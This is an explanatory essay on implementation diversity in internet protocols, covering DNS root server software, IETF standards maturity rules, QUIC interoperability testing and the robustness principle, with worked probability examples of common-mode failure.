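# Common standards, different code: implementation diversity in internet protocols, DNS root servers and Ethereum, and whether AI could copy it

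## What does it mean to standardize an interface and vary the code behind it?

Implementation diversity means using several independently written programs that follow the same written rules in one system. Engineers adopt it so that one team's mistake does not stop everything that depends on the rules. Internet protocols have worked this way for decades. It is a deliberate goal for operators at the top level of the domain name system and for the developers of Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without a central owner).

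The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's directory. A computer sends it a name, such as that of a website, and receives a numerical address. Several programs can give that reply, including BIND, which the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC) maintains, and NSD, which the Dutch non-profit NLnet Labs wrote. *Response Differences between NSD and other DNS Servers* (Jansen and Wijngaards, 2006) compares their replies to a query for the administrative record of foo.bar, a name that did not exist at the time. Both programs returned the code for "no such name", so whoever asked would have learned the same thing from either. BIND's reply carried a record with a lifetime of zero seconds, while NSD's carried the same record with a lifetime of 86,400 seconds, or one day, because BIND followed a draft rule that was not yet a published standard.

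Jansen and Wijngaards then replayed 2,244,616 recorded queries to the root, the top level of the directory. Only 59,161 pairs of replies, or 2.6%, matched byte for byte. Once the comparison software had removed differences in compression, ordering and capitalisation, 66% matched. They sorted the remaining 769,753 pairs by cause. In more than half, the reply had run out of room and the two programs had included different supplementary address records. They judged that none of the differences would cause problems for a resolver, the server that looks up domain names on a user's behalf. They worked for NLnet Labs and so were assessing their own product, but they published every category of difference with its count, so outsiders can check their reasoning.

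BIND and NSD follow the same specification, the written rules for what messages a system exchanges and how it must respond to them. Each is an implementation, a program that carries out the specification. Specifications can have gaps. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), the rulebook of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), allows a specification to leave "one or more parameters or options unspecified". For instance, NSD answers a DNS query that contains no question with a "format error", while BIND answers with "refused", because no rule sets the error code for that case.

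Interoperability is the ability of separately written implementations to work together correctly. Even specialists have found the term somewhat confusing. In June 2000, a participant on a standards mailing list asked whether it meant that one program could read what another produced, or that two programs would handle the same input in the same way. Alvestrand answered with Bradner's text, under which interoperable components are "functionally equivalent or interchangeable". Huston (2021), in *Running Code*, similarly says that an implementation should be unable to tell whether it is communicating with a copy of itself or with somebody else's work. Interoperable implementations therefore don't have to produce identical bytes. BIND and NSD serve the same resolvers even though their output differs 97% of the time.

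Implementation diversity also requires that the programs be written separately, since two copies of BIND under different names would interoperate perfectly but fail on the same bugs. NSD's *REQUIREMENTS*, the project's statement of its design goals, lists "code diversity" directly after conformity to the DNS standards and states that NSD shares neither code nor design with other implementations. According to NSRC's *dns software overview*, the motive was the risk that a single bug would disable every BIND server. An operator can also run different programs within one service. The operator of B-Root, one of the DNS root servers, announced in *bind and knot* (2021) that it was running both BIND and Knot, a DNS program from the Czech organisation CZ.NIC, "to promote software diversity".

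A second implementation also helps to find mistakes in the first. Differential testing means giving the same input to several implementations and investigating any difference in output. Karrenberg and Rozendaal's *Response Differences Between Bind 8.4.4 and NSD 2.0.0* compared older versions of the two programs and found 343 differences in 899,262 replies to root queries, mostly in the choice of error code for queries of an unknown kind. The paper also lists faults that such comparisons had exposed in earlier releases. For example, BIND had been sending the same set of records twice in one reply, contrary to the standard, which a later release fixed. However, a new program tested against an old one can acquire the old one's errors even if the two share no code. NSD's developers planned to test against BIND and to consider a compatibility option if the two differed substantially.

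A common-mode failure is the failure of several components at once from one shared cause. Electropedia's entry *common mode failure* (2014) uses nearly the same wording, and nuclear engineers at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) speak of "common cause failures". Reliability engineers worry about these failures because they can "violate the effects of redundancy", as Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. For example, running a service on a hundred servers protects it against a broken disk, but if they all run the same program, a malformed query that crashes one server can crash the others too.

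### Four combinations of interface and code

An interface is the behaviour that one part of a system can rely on from another, and the code is whatever produces that behaviour. The Open Group's standard for the UNIX family of operating systems "defines an interface, not an implementation", and gives no details of how any function works inside. Fixing an interface permits several implementations, but somebody still has to write them and users have to run them. Sharing an interface and sharing code are therefore separate choices, which combine in four ways.

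BIND, Knot and NSD are DNS servers that have the same interface but different code. An operator who learns of a fatal bug in one can switch to another, and the resolvers that query it need no change.

Browsers that implemented Web SQL, a proposed way for a web page to store data in a database inside the browser, shared both the interface and the code behind it. Hickson (2010), in *Web SQL Database*, recorded that the World Wide Web Consortium stopped work on it because every interested implementor had used the same database software, SQLite, and the consortium needed "multiple independent implementations" to proceed. The draft had left the exact dialect of SQL, the database query language, for a later version to define, so in the meantime SQLite's behaviour served as the definition. In a comment under Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010), Arun Ranganathan objected that "do what SQLite does" was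 not a good standard, and that changes between SQLite releases could introduce instability. According to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*, Firefox never offered the feature, the developers of Safari's engine removed it in 2019, and Chrome's developers later began removing it too.

Computer networks of the 1970s and 1980s had different interfaces and different code. IBM sold SNA, Digital had DECnet, Apple had AppleTalk and Wang had WangNet. Huston recalls that customers who bought one vendor's mainframe had to buy everything else from that vendor, because other equipment would not work with it. A bug in DECnet could hardly have spread to an IBM network. But a Digital customer whose network was down could not switch temporarily to IBM's, so the variety did little to help any one customer.

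The remaining combination, different interfaces over the same code, is the easiest to overlook. Safari offered Web SQL to web pages and Firefox did not. But InfoQ's *Web SQL Database* (2010) notes that Firefox 3 also contained SQLite, which it used to store bookmarks and browsing history. A flaw in SQLite could therefore have affected both browsers, despite their different interfaces.

Protection against a bad bug therefore requires both different code, which keeps the bug from affecting every machine, and a common interface, which lets the unaffected machines take over the work.

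### A worked example with three implementations

An example with invented figures shows how much protection to expect. Suppose a service runs on many servers and works as long as more than half of them are up. Each implementation has a 2% chance per year of a fatal bug, meaning one that stops every server running it. If all the servers run one implementation, the chance of total failure in a year is 2%.

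Now let three implementations each run a third of the servers, and let their bugs be independent, so that a bug in one makes a bug in another no more likely. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Some outage is thus about three times as likely as before. But a single failure leaves two thirds of the servers up, and the service continues. It stops only if at least two implementations fail, and the chance of that is

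3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%, about a seventeenth of the original risk. Even this is on the high side, because it treats two bugs in the same year as simultaneous, when one team might well have repaired its program before the other's broke.

Diversity does not change the average loss, because each implementation is as likely to fail as the single one was. With one implementation, a 2% chance of losing every server gives an expected loss of 2% of the servers. With three, each has a 2% chance of taking down a third of the servers, so the expected loss is still 2%. Diversity replaces a rare total failure with more frequent partial ones, which is worthwhile only if the service can keep running through a partial failure.

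The trade-off also depends on how evenly the implementations are spread across the servers. If one runs on 60% of them and the other two on 20% each, a bug in the largest is enough to stop the service. The risk of total failure is back at 2%, and the 5.9% chance of some outage remains. The operator has to maintain three programs but gets no added protection against total failure, the outcome that matters most.

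Independence was the generous assumption. Add a 0.5% yearly chance of a cause that all three implementations share, such as an error in the specification that three careful teams each carried out faithfully. The chance of total failure becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.0062,

or 0.62%. The shared cause is a quarter as likely as an ordinary bug in any one implementation, yet it accounts for four fifths of the risk. A single implementation exposed to the same cause would fail with a chance of 2.5%, so three implementations are now about four times safer than one, where before they were seventeen times safer. Writing more of them hardly helps. Five equal implementations would bring the risk from coincident bugs down to 0.008%, but the total would still be 0.51%, and no number of further teams could push it below 0.5%.

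This is because the probability of a coincidence is a product of small probabilities, so it shrinks very fast, while a shared cause needs to happen only once. In this example, a shared cause with a probability of just 0.12% would do as much harm as all the coincidences together. The value of diversity in a real system therefore depends on how the implementations might fail together, and the number of implementations is only a weak guide to that.

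### What each system needs in order to keep working

The risk also depends a good deal on the assumption that more than half the servers must stay up. The table shows the risk for three equal implementations under different requirements. With one implementation, the risk is 2% in every row, or 2.5% when the shared cause is included.

| The service works while it has | Yearly risk of stopping, independent bugs | Yearly risk of stopping, with the shared cause |
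|---|---|---|
| any one server | 0.0008% | 0.50% |
| more than half its servers | 0.12% | 0.62% |
| more than two thirds of its servers | 5.9% | 6.4% |

The DNS root tolerates the failure of one implementation almost as well as any system could. Rendek reports in *new instance of dns root server makes internet history* that the root servers are equal peers, and a resolver can choose any of them. The resolver can get what it needs as long as one root server answers, so the failure of one implementation does little harm if another is still running.

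Ethereum is near the other end. Separate teams write its clients, the programs that implement the protocol, in different programming languages to a common specification, according to *Client diversity*, a page of Ethereum's documentation. But participants holding two thirds of the stake, the deposited ether, must agree before a block of transactions becomes final. If three clients have equal shares and one fails, the other two have exactly two thirds, which leaves no margin for anyone who is offline. By the table's arithmetic, such a system would stop more often with three implementations than with one. Diversity still helps by preventing a worse failure than a pause. If everyone ran the same faulty program, they could all agree on the same wrong block.

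In internet protocols, whether a conversation works depends on the two machines in it, not on how many other servers are running. If three implementations have equal shares and machines pair up at random, a fatal bug in one implementation breaks every conversation that has it at either end, which is five ninths of the total. If every machine ran the same implementation, the bug would break all of them. Variety also adds a risk that a single code base largely avoids, which is that two working programs may implement different interpretations of the specification and fail to communicate. Three implementations form three pairs that have to work together, five form ten, and any gap in the specification can cause trouble in each pair.

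## How do internet standards bodies get several working versions of one protocol?

Gaps in a specification are hard to find by reading it, because the people who wrote it know what they meant and miss the places where a stranger would have to guess. The IETF therefore treats working software as evidence about the text. *Running code at IETF* (2021), the version of Huston's essay published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, recounts the dispute with a rival project during which IETF engineers adopted this habit.

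By the 1980s, customers who depended on IBM or Digital wanted a standard that would let them buy each part of a network from a different vendor. Two international standards organisations, the ISO and the IEC, set out to write one, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). They settled disagreements by compromise. Their transport standard, for example, included two technologies that could not work together. Huston also cites the committee behind Asynchronous Transfer Mode, a design for moving data in small cells. Its members could not agree on whether each cell should carry 32 or 64 bytes of data, so they chose 48. Governments wrote OSI into their purchasing rules, although the existing implementations were fragmentary and Huston doubts that they interoperated in any useful way.

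Meanwhile, a US defence research agency had paid for an implementation of TCP/IP, the internet's own protocols, and developers at Berkeley released it as open source with the Unix operating system, so anyone could have a working network for almost nothing. In mid-1992 the Internet Architecture Board, a senior committee of internet engineers, nevertheless recommended using part of OSI to cope with the internet's growth. Engineers objected strongly enough to reverse the decision, and at the IETF's July meeting Dave Clark of MIT summed up their attitude: "We reject kings, presidents, and voting. We believe in rough consensus and running code."

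Huston takes "running code" to mean that a stranger could use the specification alone to write a program that works with everyone else's. A first implementation is weak evidence of this, because its developers have often talked to the people who wrote the specification or wrote it themselves. A second team working only from the text is a much better test. This habit may not be why TCP/IP won, since Huston also mentions that the large vendors were reluctant to give up their own networks for OSI and that Berkeley's software was free.

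### From draft to Internet Standard

A specification starts as an Internet-Draft, which has no official standing. After at least two weeks of open review, a working group can recommend it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee that approves standards. The IESG then asks the whole IETF for final comments. If the IESG approves the draft, the editors publish it as a numbered Request for Comments (RFC) with the status of Proposed Standard.

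To become a Proposed Standard, a specification must be stable, have had significant review and have no known technical omissions. It usually needs no implementation, according to the June 2026 draft of a new rulebook by Salz and Bradner, although the IESG can ask for one if the specification affects the core of the internet. In June 2026, for instance, the IETF published QUERY, a new type of web request for searches, as a Proposed Standard. @IT's *GETでもPOSTでもない HTTP新メソッド「QUERY」が標準化へ* (2026), a Japanese trade-press article, explains that the status means the text is mature enough to implement, and that wide support in browsers and servers is still to come.

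The higher level is Internet Standard. A specification must first spend at least six months as a Proposed Standard. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, then set four conditions:

- At least two independent implementations interoperate, with widespread deployment and successful operational experience.
- The specification has no reported errors that would stop a new implementation from working with the deployed ones.
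- It has no unused features that greatly complicate implementation.
- If it requires patented technology, at least two implementers have separately obtained licences.

The conditions about errors and unused features help diversity too, because they make it cheaper to write a third implementation.

Until 2011 there was a level in between, Draft Standard, which required a written report that two implementations from different code bases worked together. Housley and colleagues abolished it because very few specifications had advanced in the previous decade. They also dropped the report, reasoning that deployment and use are enough to show interoperability. An Internet Standard still needs two independent implementations, so Huston goes too far in concluding that the IETF no longer has a formal requirement for running code. But he is nearly right in practice, because so few specifications advance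 far enough for the requirement to apply.

In August 2021 Huston counted 3,806 Proposed Standards, 139 documents still at the abolished middle level, and 122 documents that were Internet Standards or parts of one. These add up to 4,067, which is also what remains after subtracting his other categories from all RFCs. Of that total, 94% were Proposed Standards and 3% were Internet Standards. Huston instead gives 79% and 2.5% of the standards track, using a total of 4,832 that does not match his counts.

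The new rulebook would not change this. Its June 2026 draft still requires two implementations for an Internet Standard and usually none for a Proposed Standard. IETF's *WG Action* describes the working group's task as "narrow updates" to the existing rules. In July 2026 the group was reviewing draft 11, according to IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*. The minutes of its meeting that month, in IETF (2026), record agreement on further edits and support for a charter amendment under which the result "shall document current policy accurately". The group's IETF mailing list shows no announcement of publication up to 17 September.

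### What an implementation report shows

When written reports were still compulsory, their quality varied a lot. *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports for Advancement to Draft Standard* (Dusseault and Sparks, 2009) reproduces one that was a list of companies, including Cray, IBM and HP, and calls it insufficient because it did not explain how anyone knew that these companies' products interoperated.

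They preferred the report on RTP, a protocol for live audio and video, which went through the protocol feature by feature. Several pairs of programs had exchanged the messages in which a receiver describes the quality of the stream. But one method for sending RTP over TCP had no implementations, so the report marked it as a failure and noted its removal from the specification. Without this check, every later team would have had to decide whether to implement a feature that nobody used.

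A report could also be very short. The one on SMTP pipelining, which lets a mail program send several commands without waiting for each reply, named seven implementations and said no problems had been reported after wide deployment. Dusseault and Sparks thought this was enough. They considered a survey of implementers or operators more informative than laboratory results for a protocol already in wide use.

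They also said that independent implementations should come from different people at different organisations, using different code and protocol libraries. If an undeployed protocol has only two implementations, the report should give their "genealogy", meaning the libraries they use or where their code came from. The IESG could accept less independence if there was evidence that the programs worked together because the protocol was good, and not because of common code or private understandings between the teams. The IETF does not audit these reports, and its public archive, *Implementation reports*, disclaims any endorsement of their accuracy. A report is therefore mostly a statement by people who want their protocol to advance, although competitors who know that a claim is false can object during the final comment period.

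### Should the code come before publication?

By the time a specification is a candidate for Internet Standard, many people have usually deployed it, so fixing an ambiguity means changing software already in use. In July 2021 SIDROPS, an IETF working group on secure routing operations, discussed a proposal to require at least two implementations earlier, before the group sent a draft to the IESG for publication.

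According to Huston, other groups already differed on this. The group responsible for BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach, commonly asked for implementation reports before advancing a draft, though unevenly. In the DNS operations group, some software vendors were so tired of new features that they refused to implement any draft until the IETF had published it. Requiring two implementations before publication would have caused a deadlock there.

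Huston expected the SIDROPS proposal to add to the confusion about what the IETF requires. He thinks the market can show whether a specification is clear enough to implement, and he points out that nobody can tell in advance whether a protocol will still work with billions of devices. He is right about scale, and testing two prototypes would reveal little about it. But buyers would probably struggle to detect an ambiguous specification, because they see only finished products, whose developers may already have worked around the ambiguity privately.

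### Testing QUIC programs against each other

QUIC is a newer transport protocol that carries web traffic. Many teams had tested their QUIC programs against each other for years before the IETF published the protocol as a Proposed Standard in 2021. At first they tested by hand. Rath, Schemmel and Wehrle (2018), in *Interoperability-Guided Testing of QUIC Implementations using Symbolic Execution*, warned that manual tests could hardly cover every edge case of such a complex protocol. IETF's *Automating interoperability testing to improve open standards for the Internet* (2020) also describes manual testing as inconsistent.

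*Automating QUIC interoperability testing* (Seemann and Iyengar, 2020) presented an automated replacement, which ten implementations were already using. Each team supplies its program in a container, a package that runs the same way on any machine. The test software starts one team's client and another team's server, connects them through a simulated network and checks whether they complete a task. Because the network is simulated, a team can repeat a failed test under the same conditions.

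The results form a table of clients against servers, which the QUIC Interop Runner website updates several times a day. *run_endpoint.sh*, a script that connects one QUIC program to the tests, lists some of the tasks:

| Test | What the two programs must do |
|---|---|
| Handshake | set up an encrypted connection |
| Transfer | send data in both directions |
| Multiconnect | make several connections one after another |
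| Retry | validate a token that the server issued to the client |
| Resumption | resume an earlier encrypted session |

If ten implementations each supply a client and a server, there are 100 combinations per test, and 90 of them involve two different teams. The pattern of failures helps locate the fault. If one client fails against every server, the client is probably wrong. If half the clients work only with half the servers, and the remaining clients only with the remaining servers, the teams have probably read the specification in two ways, and the working group needs to decide which one it meant. A team testing its own client only against its own server would have seen no failure under either reading.

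The table covers only the behaviour that somebody has written a test for, which will also be true of conformance tests for AI interfaces. Rath and colleagues searched further with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and works out which values would lead it down each path in the code. It can therefore find cases that no tester thought of. Neither conformance tests nor symbolic execution is likely to find a mistake in the specification that every team has faithfully implemented. KeyTrap, a flaw in the security rules for DNS, was a mistake of this kind.

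### Why tolerance makes new implementations harder

Early internet engineers also had an easier way to deal with ambiguity. The 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol acknowledges "the possibility of differing interpretations" and advises developers to make their programs conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Engineers call this the robustness principle.

Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue against relying on the robustness principle. They agree that a program should survive faulty or hostile messages without crashing, but they object to programs that silently accept a faulty message or guess what it meant and carry on. The Internet Architecture Board published the document as informational, so it is not binding.

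They argue that, over several years, a tolerated mistake can effectively become part of a protocol, although it appears in no specification. Suppose a popular server sends a malformed field and clients accept it. The server's developers see no failures, so they have no reason to fix it. Anyone who writes a new client must accept the field too, or the client won't work with the popular server. Engineers describe programs that reproduce such mistakes as "bug-for-bug compatible".

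This happened with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS client's first message can include optional extensions in any order. Some widely deployed servers dropped the connection if the last extension was empty, so client developers had to put a non-empty one last. A team working only from the specification could not have known this.

Thomson and Schinazi think that a protocol tends to settle into one of two stable states. If most programs reject errors, a new program with a mistake fails at once and its developers repair it. If most programs tolerate errors, a new program has to tolerate the same ones. The second state is bad for implementation diversity because each tolerated bug makes another implementation harder to write. Its developers have to discover the bugs by experiment, and few organisations can test at the scale of the internet. New programs may then be confined to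 niche uses, where they can drift further from the rest.

Tolerance still has some merit. Thomson and Schinazi accept that specifications will always have flaws, and that publishing them early probably contributed to the internet's success. When one developer is strict and everyone else is lenient, users also tend to blame the strict program for refusing to connect. Strictness works best if most developers adopt it early, before anyone depends on the errors.

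Thomson and Schinazi's alternative is to keep maintaining the specification. Developers report an ambiguity, the working group corrects the text, and everyone updates their software. The original BGP specification, for example, required a router to reset its whole connection to a neighbour after receiving an invalid update. Many developers ignored this and discarded only the affected route. The IETF eventually documented their practice and gave precise rules for each kind of error. This approach depends on software updates, which Thomson and Schinazi acknowledge some deployed systems rarely or never get.

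Replacing a protocol has its own dangers. In a 2026 post on his website, Low Entropy, Thomson criticised a proposal to keep the basic structure of TLS but change how the two sides agree on encryption keys. He warned that replacements lose uses of the old protocol that their designers did not know about. HTTP/2, for instance, lost the ability to authenticate a client in the middle of a request. Unless everyone moves to the new protocol, programs also split into two groups that cannot communicate, and the implementations lose the common interface that made them interchangeable.

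### Diversity after the standard is finished

The two-implementation rule tests a specification. It does not require anyone to keep using both implementations, or to write a second one where none exists. For example, all implementations of Web SQL relied on SQLite, so they were not independent by Dusseault and Sparks's definition. The W3C stopped work on Web SQL, which kept SQLite's behaviour from becoming a web standard, but nobody wrote an independent version in response.

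The IETF's conditions also don't limit one implementation's share of users. Two implementations with 90% and 10% of users could satisfy them if the smaller one counts as widely deployed. Housley and colleagues imposed no review cycle at either level, so nobody has to check later whether the conditions still hold. If one implementation's developers abandon it, the specification remains an Internet Standard unless somebody asks the IESG to change its status.

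Web browsers have lost diversity in this way. A browser's engine turns a page's code into what the user sees. Opera gave up its own engine in 2013 and Microsoft replaced its own in 2020, and both companies now build on Blink, the engine that Google develops for Chrome. The main alternatives are Apple's WebKit, which Safari uses, and Mozilla's Gecko, which Firefox uses. Chrome alone has accounted for well over half of worldwide browsing for years, and other browsers use Blink too, so a serious bug in Blink would affect most users. Blink and WebKit are not wholly independent either, since Google started Blink in 2013 from a copy of WebKit's code. Web standards that had been tested partly with Microsoft's old engine kept their status after Microsoft stopped developing it.

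## What software do the DNS root servers run, and what does the variety protect against?

The organisations that run the DNS root servers are free to choose their own software, just as browser makers were free to converge on one engine, but the root operators try to avoid identical designs. In *The challenges of operating a root name server*, Liman (2020) of Netnod, the Swedish company that operates one of the root servers, writes that the operators' close contact with each other helps them do this.

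A root server directs a resolver to the next level of the directory. Suppose a user wants www.example.com and the resolver has nothing stored. The resolver asks a root server, which replies with the names and addresses of the servers for .com. A .com server then points to the servers for example.com, and one of those servers supplies the numerical address. If the user types .cmo by mistake, the root server replies that no such domain exists.

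There are 13 named root servers, lettered A to M, but 12 operators, because Verisign, the company that manages .com, runs both A and J (Weinberg and Barber, 2015). According to Make Tech Easier (2026), 13 was the largest number of names that fitted comfortably into an early DNS message. Each letter stands for many machines in many cities that share one address, and internet routing sends each query to a nearby one. This is called anycast. On 11 August 2026, the operators ran 2,003 server installations in total.

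Resolver software usually comes with a built-in list of the root servers and their addresses, according to the *Root Name Servers* page of IANA, which manages the root's contents. A resolver tends to use the root servers that have replied fastest. If one doesn't reply in time, the resolver sends the same query to another.

Most lookups never reach the root, because resolvers cache (store and reuse) earlier replies. According to the operators' *FAQ*, typically less than 1% of queries require a new contact with the root, and resolvers can keep root records for up to two days. If every root server stopped at once, a resolver that had stored the .com record an hour earlier could keep finding .com names for another 47 hours. But resolvers store the record at different times. If each renews it on expiry, about a quarter would lose .com within 12 hours, half within a day and all within two days.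 A user looking for a rare domain that the resolver had not stored would notice immediately. The operators cite research that caching is very effective against attacks shorter than the cache lifetime, though it protects better against a ten-minute attack than one lasting half a day.

### A fatal query, with one program and with several

In July 2015 ISC fixed a bug in BIND that let anyone crash a server with a single malformed query. If every root server ran the same program, and it had a similar bug triggered by a lookup for one unusual top-level name, that lookup could crash any of them.

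1. An attacker asks a resolver for the peculiar name. The resolver has no stored reply, so it sends a query to K, and anycast carries it to the nearest K server.
2. The K server crashes without replying.
3. After a short wait the resolver sends the same query to another letter, and the nearest server for that letter crashes too. The resolver may go through several more letters before it gives up.
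4. The operators take the dead servers out of the routing system, so queries from the area travel to servers further away. The next copy of the fatal query takes the same route and crashes those.
5. The attacker repeats the lookup through resolvers in other countries. Restarting a server helps only until another copy arrives.

Retrying normally protects users from an outage, but in this case it spreads it. The attacker doesn't need to locate the 2,000 installations, because resolvers deliver the query to them.

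If some of the letters run NSD, the resolver crashes a K server as before, then moves on to H, where NSD replies that the name does not exist. The resolver stores this reply and stops asking. If six of the 13 letters run the faulty program and the resolver tries letters in random order, each lookup crashes 0.75 servers on average, compared with up to 13 when all of them run it. Other people's resolvers are briefly delayed whenever they try a crashed server, then get their answer from a working one. The operators of the affected letters have time to install a fix or another program.

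The remaining servers also need spare capacity for the extra queries, and an accident in June 2026 suggests that they have a good deal of it. After a software update, resolvers in several related networks sent so many queries that traffic to the whole root doubled for about a week, from 1.6 to 3.2 million queries a second. The Root Server Operators' *June 2026 Traffic Increase* (2026) reports that this had no measurable effect on any operator's service and that nobody took countermeasures. If half the root stopped and resolvers spread their queries evenly over the rest, traffic to the remaining servers would also double. A real failure would probably strain them somewhat more, since resolvers repeat queries that get no reply.

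### How a second program reached the root

Jon Postel and Paul Mockapetris set up the first root server in 1984. According to a draft history by RSSAC, the committee that advises on the root server system, it ran JEEVES, a program Mockapetris wrote. By the early 2000s BIND was the most common DNS program, and most, perhaps all, of the root servers ran it.

The RIPE NCC, the internet registry for Europe and its neighbouring regions, operated K-Root and worked with NLnet Labs on NSD because it wanted an alternative to BIND. According to a passage from the history that Sheng (2016) quoted on a mailing list, the RIPE NCC contributed requirements, design advice and laboratory tests. BIND can work both as a resolver and as a server that answers from its own records, whereas NLnet Labs designed NSD only for the second job.

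Karrenberg (2003), in *k.root-servers.net Changing DNS Software at on 19.2.2003*, announced that K would switch from BIND 8 to NSD. His main reason was the lack of software diversity among the root servers, which he called a widely recognised potential vulnerability. NSD would also give K more spare capacity. On 19 February the staff converted K's servers one at a time, so for a while a query to K could reach either program. Diaz and Campbell (2003) reported under the same heading that the switch was complete at 9:25 UTC, within the half hour Karrenberg had allowed.

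Suzanne Woolf remembered the motive a little differently in the exchange preserved in Sheng's message. She recalled more concern about the number of open-source programs than about the total number, because root operators wanted to be able to inspect their code. That reason does not appear in Karrenberg's notice. Her account would explain why a commercial alternative to BIND would not have satisfied the operators.

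K's change made the root as a whole more varied, but K itself still depended on one program. B-Root avoids this by running both BIND and Knot, so a fatal bug in either should stop only some of its servers. Netnod instead relies on its experts, who Liman says are comfortable with several programs and can quickly replace one that fails. Until they did, resolvers would have to use other letters.

### What the operators disclose

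RSSAC expects the operators to publish joint reports on their diversity from time to time. It cannot make them diversify, since RSSAC's *Service Expectations of Root Server Operators* (2023) disclaims any authority to regulate or enforce. The latest joint report is the Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026), which lists the following:

| Part of the system | In use at the root |
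|---|---|
| Name-server programs | Atlas, BIND, Knot DNS, NSD |
| Operating systems | FreeBSD, NetBSD and seven distributions of Linux |
| Routing equipment and software | Arista, Bird, Cisco, FRR, Juniper, OpenBGP, Quagga |
| Server hardware | Dell, Fujitsu, Hewlett-Packard, iXsystems, Supermicro, generic Intel/AMD |
| Types of operator | exchange point provider, government agency, network service provider, non-profit, regional internet registry, registry operator, university |

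Atlas is Verisign's own system, and the other three programs are open source. The Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2025 Technical Diversity Report* (2025) lists the same four programs.

Some of the entries are not independent. All seven Linux distributions use the Linux kernel, so a kernel bug could affect all of them, and FRR's developers started from Quagga's code. The operators are probably more independent, because a university and a government agency are unlikely to lose their funding or make the same administrative mistake at the same time.

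The operators also state in the report that they made no attempt to convey how widely they use each technology. The list would look the same whether BIND ran on 95% of the servers or the four programs had equal shares, so outsiders cannot use it to compute how much of the root one bug would disable.

A survey gives a rough idea. Toorop, Thessalonikefs and colleagues (2023), in *RSSAC028 Implementation study report*, asked every operator which programs it ran. All of them replied, although some asked for confidentiality:

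| Root server | Published answer |
|---|---|
| C, E, G | BIND |
| F | BIND, with some answers withheld |
| D, H | NSD |
| L | Knot DNS and NSD |
| K | BIND, Knot DNS and NSD |
| A, B, I, J, M | confidential |

K had therefore returned to BIND, as one of three programs. At the time of the survey, a fatal BIND bug would have stopped all of C, E and G and at least part of F and K, while D, H and L would have kept running. Public statements narrow down the confidential answers. B had already announced its mix, and Weinberg and Barber had written that Verisign used a custom name server, which presumably accounts for A and J. In the worst case consistent with the survey and these statements, F, I and M ran only BIND, and the bug would have stopped six letters. The other seven would have received about 1.9 times their usual traffic, or somewhat more after partial losses at B and K. This is close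 to what the root handled in June 2026.

The estimate is crude because letters differ in how many installations they have, nobody has published the proportions within B, K and L, and operators may have changed programs since. The survey also found two proprietary programs, whereas the 2025 and 2026 reports list only Atlas. An operator may have retired the other one, or it may only have been a backup or a plan, which the survey also asked about. If an operator did retire it, the root has become slightly less varied.

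### Correct programs with different replies

Toorop and colleagues needed the survey to study new naming schemes for the root servers. RSSAC had considered such schemes and recommended further studies before any change. The researchers built a model of the root from the programs the operators had reported. They could not install the two proprietary programs, so they imitated them using test results that the owners supplied. Then they connected 25 versions of four resolver programs to the model.

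A resolver normally begins by asking a root server for the current list of root servers, and the replies fell into eight groups. In one test, the researchers sent this query over IPv4, the older form of internet addressing, in the original message format, which has room for only 512 bytes. Every program returned all 13 names but filled the remaining space differently. BIND and NSD added all 13 IPv4 addresses and two of the newer IPv6 ones. Knot added two of each. Two confidential configurations each added seven IPv4 and six IPv6 addresses, but one marked its reply as incomplete, which prompts the resolver to ask again over a slower connection. With the current names, these differences rarely matter, since a resolver needs only one working address to reach the root.

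Differences between the root server programs mattered a great deal under some of the proposed naming schemes. These schemes would have put the root servers' addresses directly into the root's own records, and BIND left those addresses out of its reply to a resolver's opening query. Most resolvers sent further queries to get them. PowerDNS Recursor did not, so it could not look up any names when only BIND servers were available. It did not have this problem with the other root programs, so an operator who tested the new names only with NSD would have missed it.

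Root-server variety could not help with another failure, in which Knot Resolver failed with every root program under one naming scheme. Toorop and colleagues point out that the operators could correct their own servers, but that nobody can quickly repair all the resolvers already in use. Variety also makes changes to the shared interface harder to test, because eight kinds of reply and 25 resolver versions give 200 combinations for each naming scheme.

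### Has a software failure ever tested the variety?

No published incident report describes a bug that stopped one name-server program at the root while the others kept running. Most incidents that operators have reported since 2015 were traffic surges, and one in 2025 was a diversion of internet routes.

The Root Server Operators' *Events of 2015-11-30* (2015) describes a flood of well-formed queries for a single domain name. Every root server's software could process these queries, but their number caused difficulty. ICANN, which operates the L root server, said afterwards that diversity was fundamental to the system's resilience and gave its independent choice of software as an example, though thirteen root servers running the same program might have coped equally well.

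A larger attack, on 23 December 2025, hit ten of the 13 letters, sparing F, G and H, and peaked at more than a terabit per second. The Root Server Operators' *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026) reports that the root remained available and that the operators know of no errors visible to users. Some lookups probably took slightly longer while resolvers tried another letter. The attack ended in under ten minutes, before anyone had taken countermeasures. The report concludes that diversity and independent operation have proved effective. The attack supports the value of spare capacity and of having several letters to try, but it is not evidence for varied software, because the attackers were filling network connections, which would have worked the same way against any name-server program.

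The case for software variety at the root therefore rests on reasoning, such as the fatal-query example. The Root Server Operators make the same argument in *Threat Mitigation For the Root Server System*, writing that different server software "limits the threat of software bugs". The lack of incidents is hard to interpret. Operators may have fixed dangerous bugs before anyone exploited them, or a few servers may have crashed without users noticing, which is the result variety is meant to produce.

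### One file for every server

All the root servers publish the same file, the root zone, which contains records about top-level domains. Verisign produces and distributes it. Liman describes an operator's system as a box that takes in the root zone and gives out DNS service. Operators can build the box as they like.

People change this file often. For example, IANA's *Root Operations Audit Report* (2026) records that .samsung had a DS record removed on 1 June 2026 and .alibaba had one added two days later. A DS record is a fingerprint of the key a domain uses to sign its data. If somebody entered a wrong fingerprint for .com and no correct one remained, BIND, NSD, Knot and Atlas would all publish the error. Resolvers that check signatures would then reject .com names, and querying another root server would return the same wrong record.

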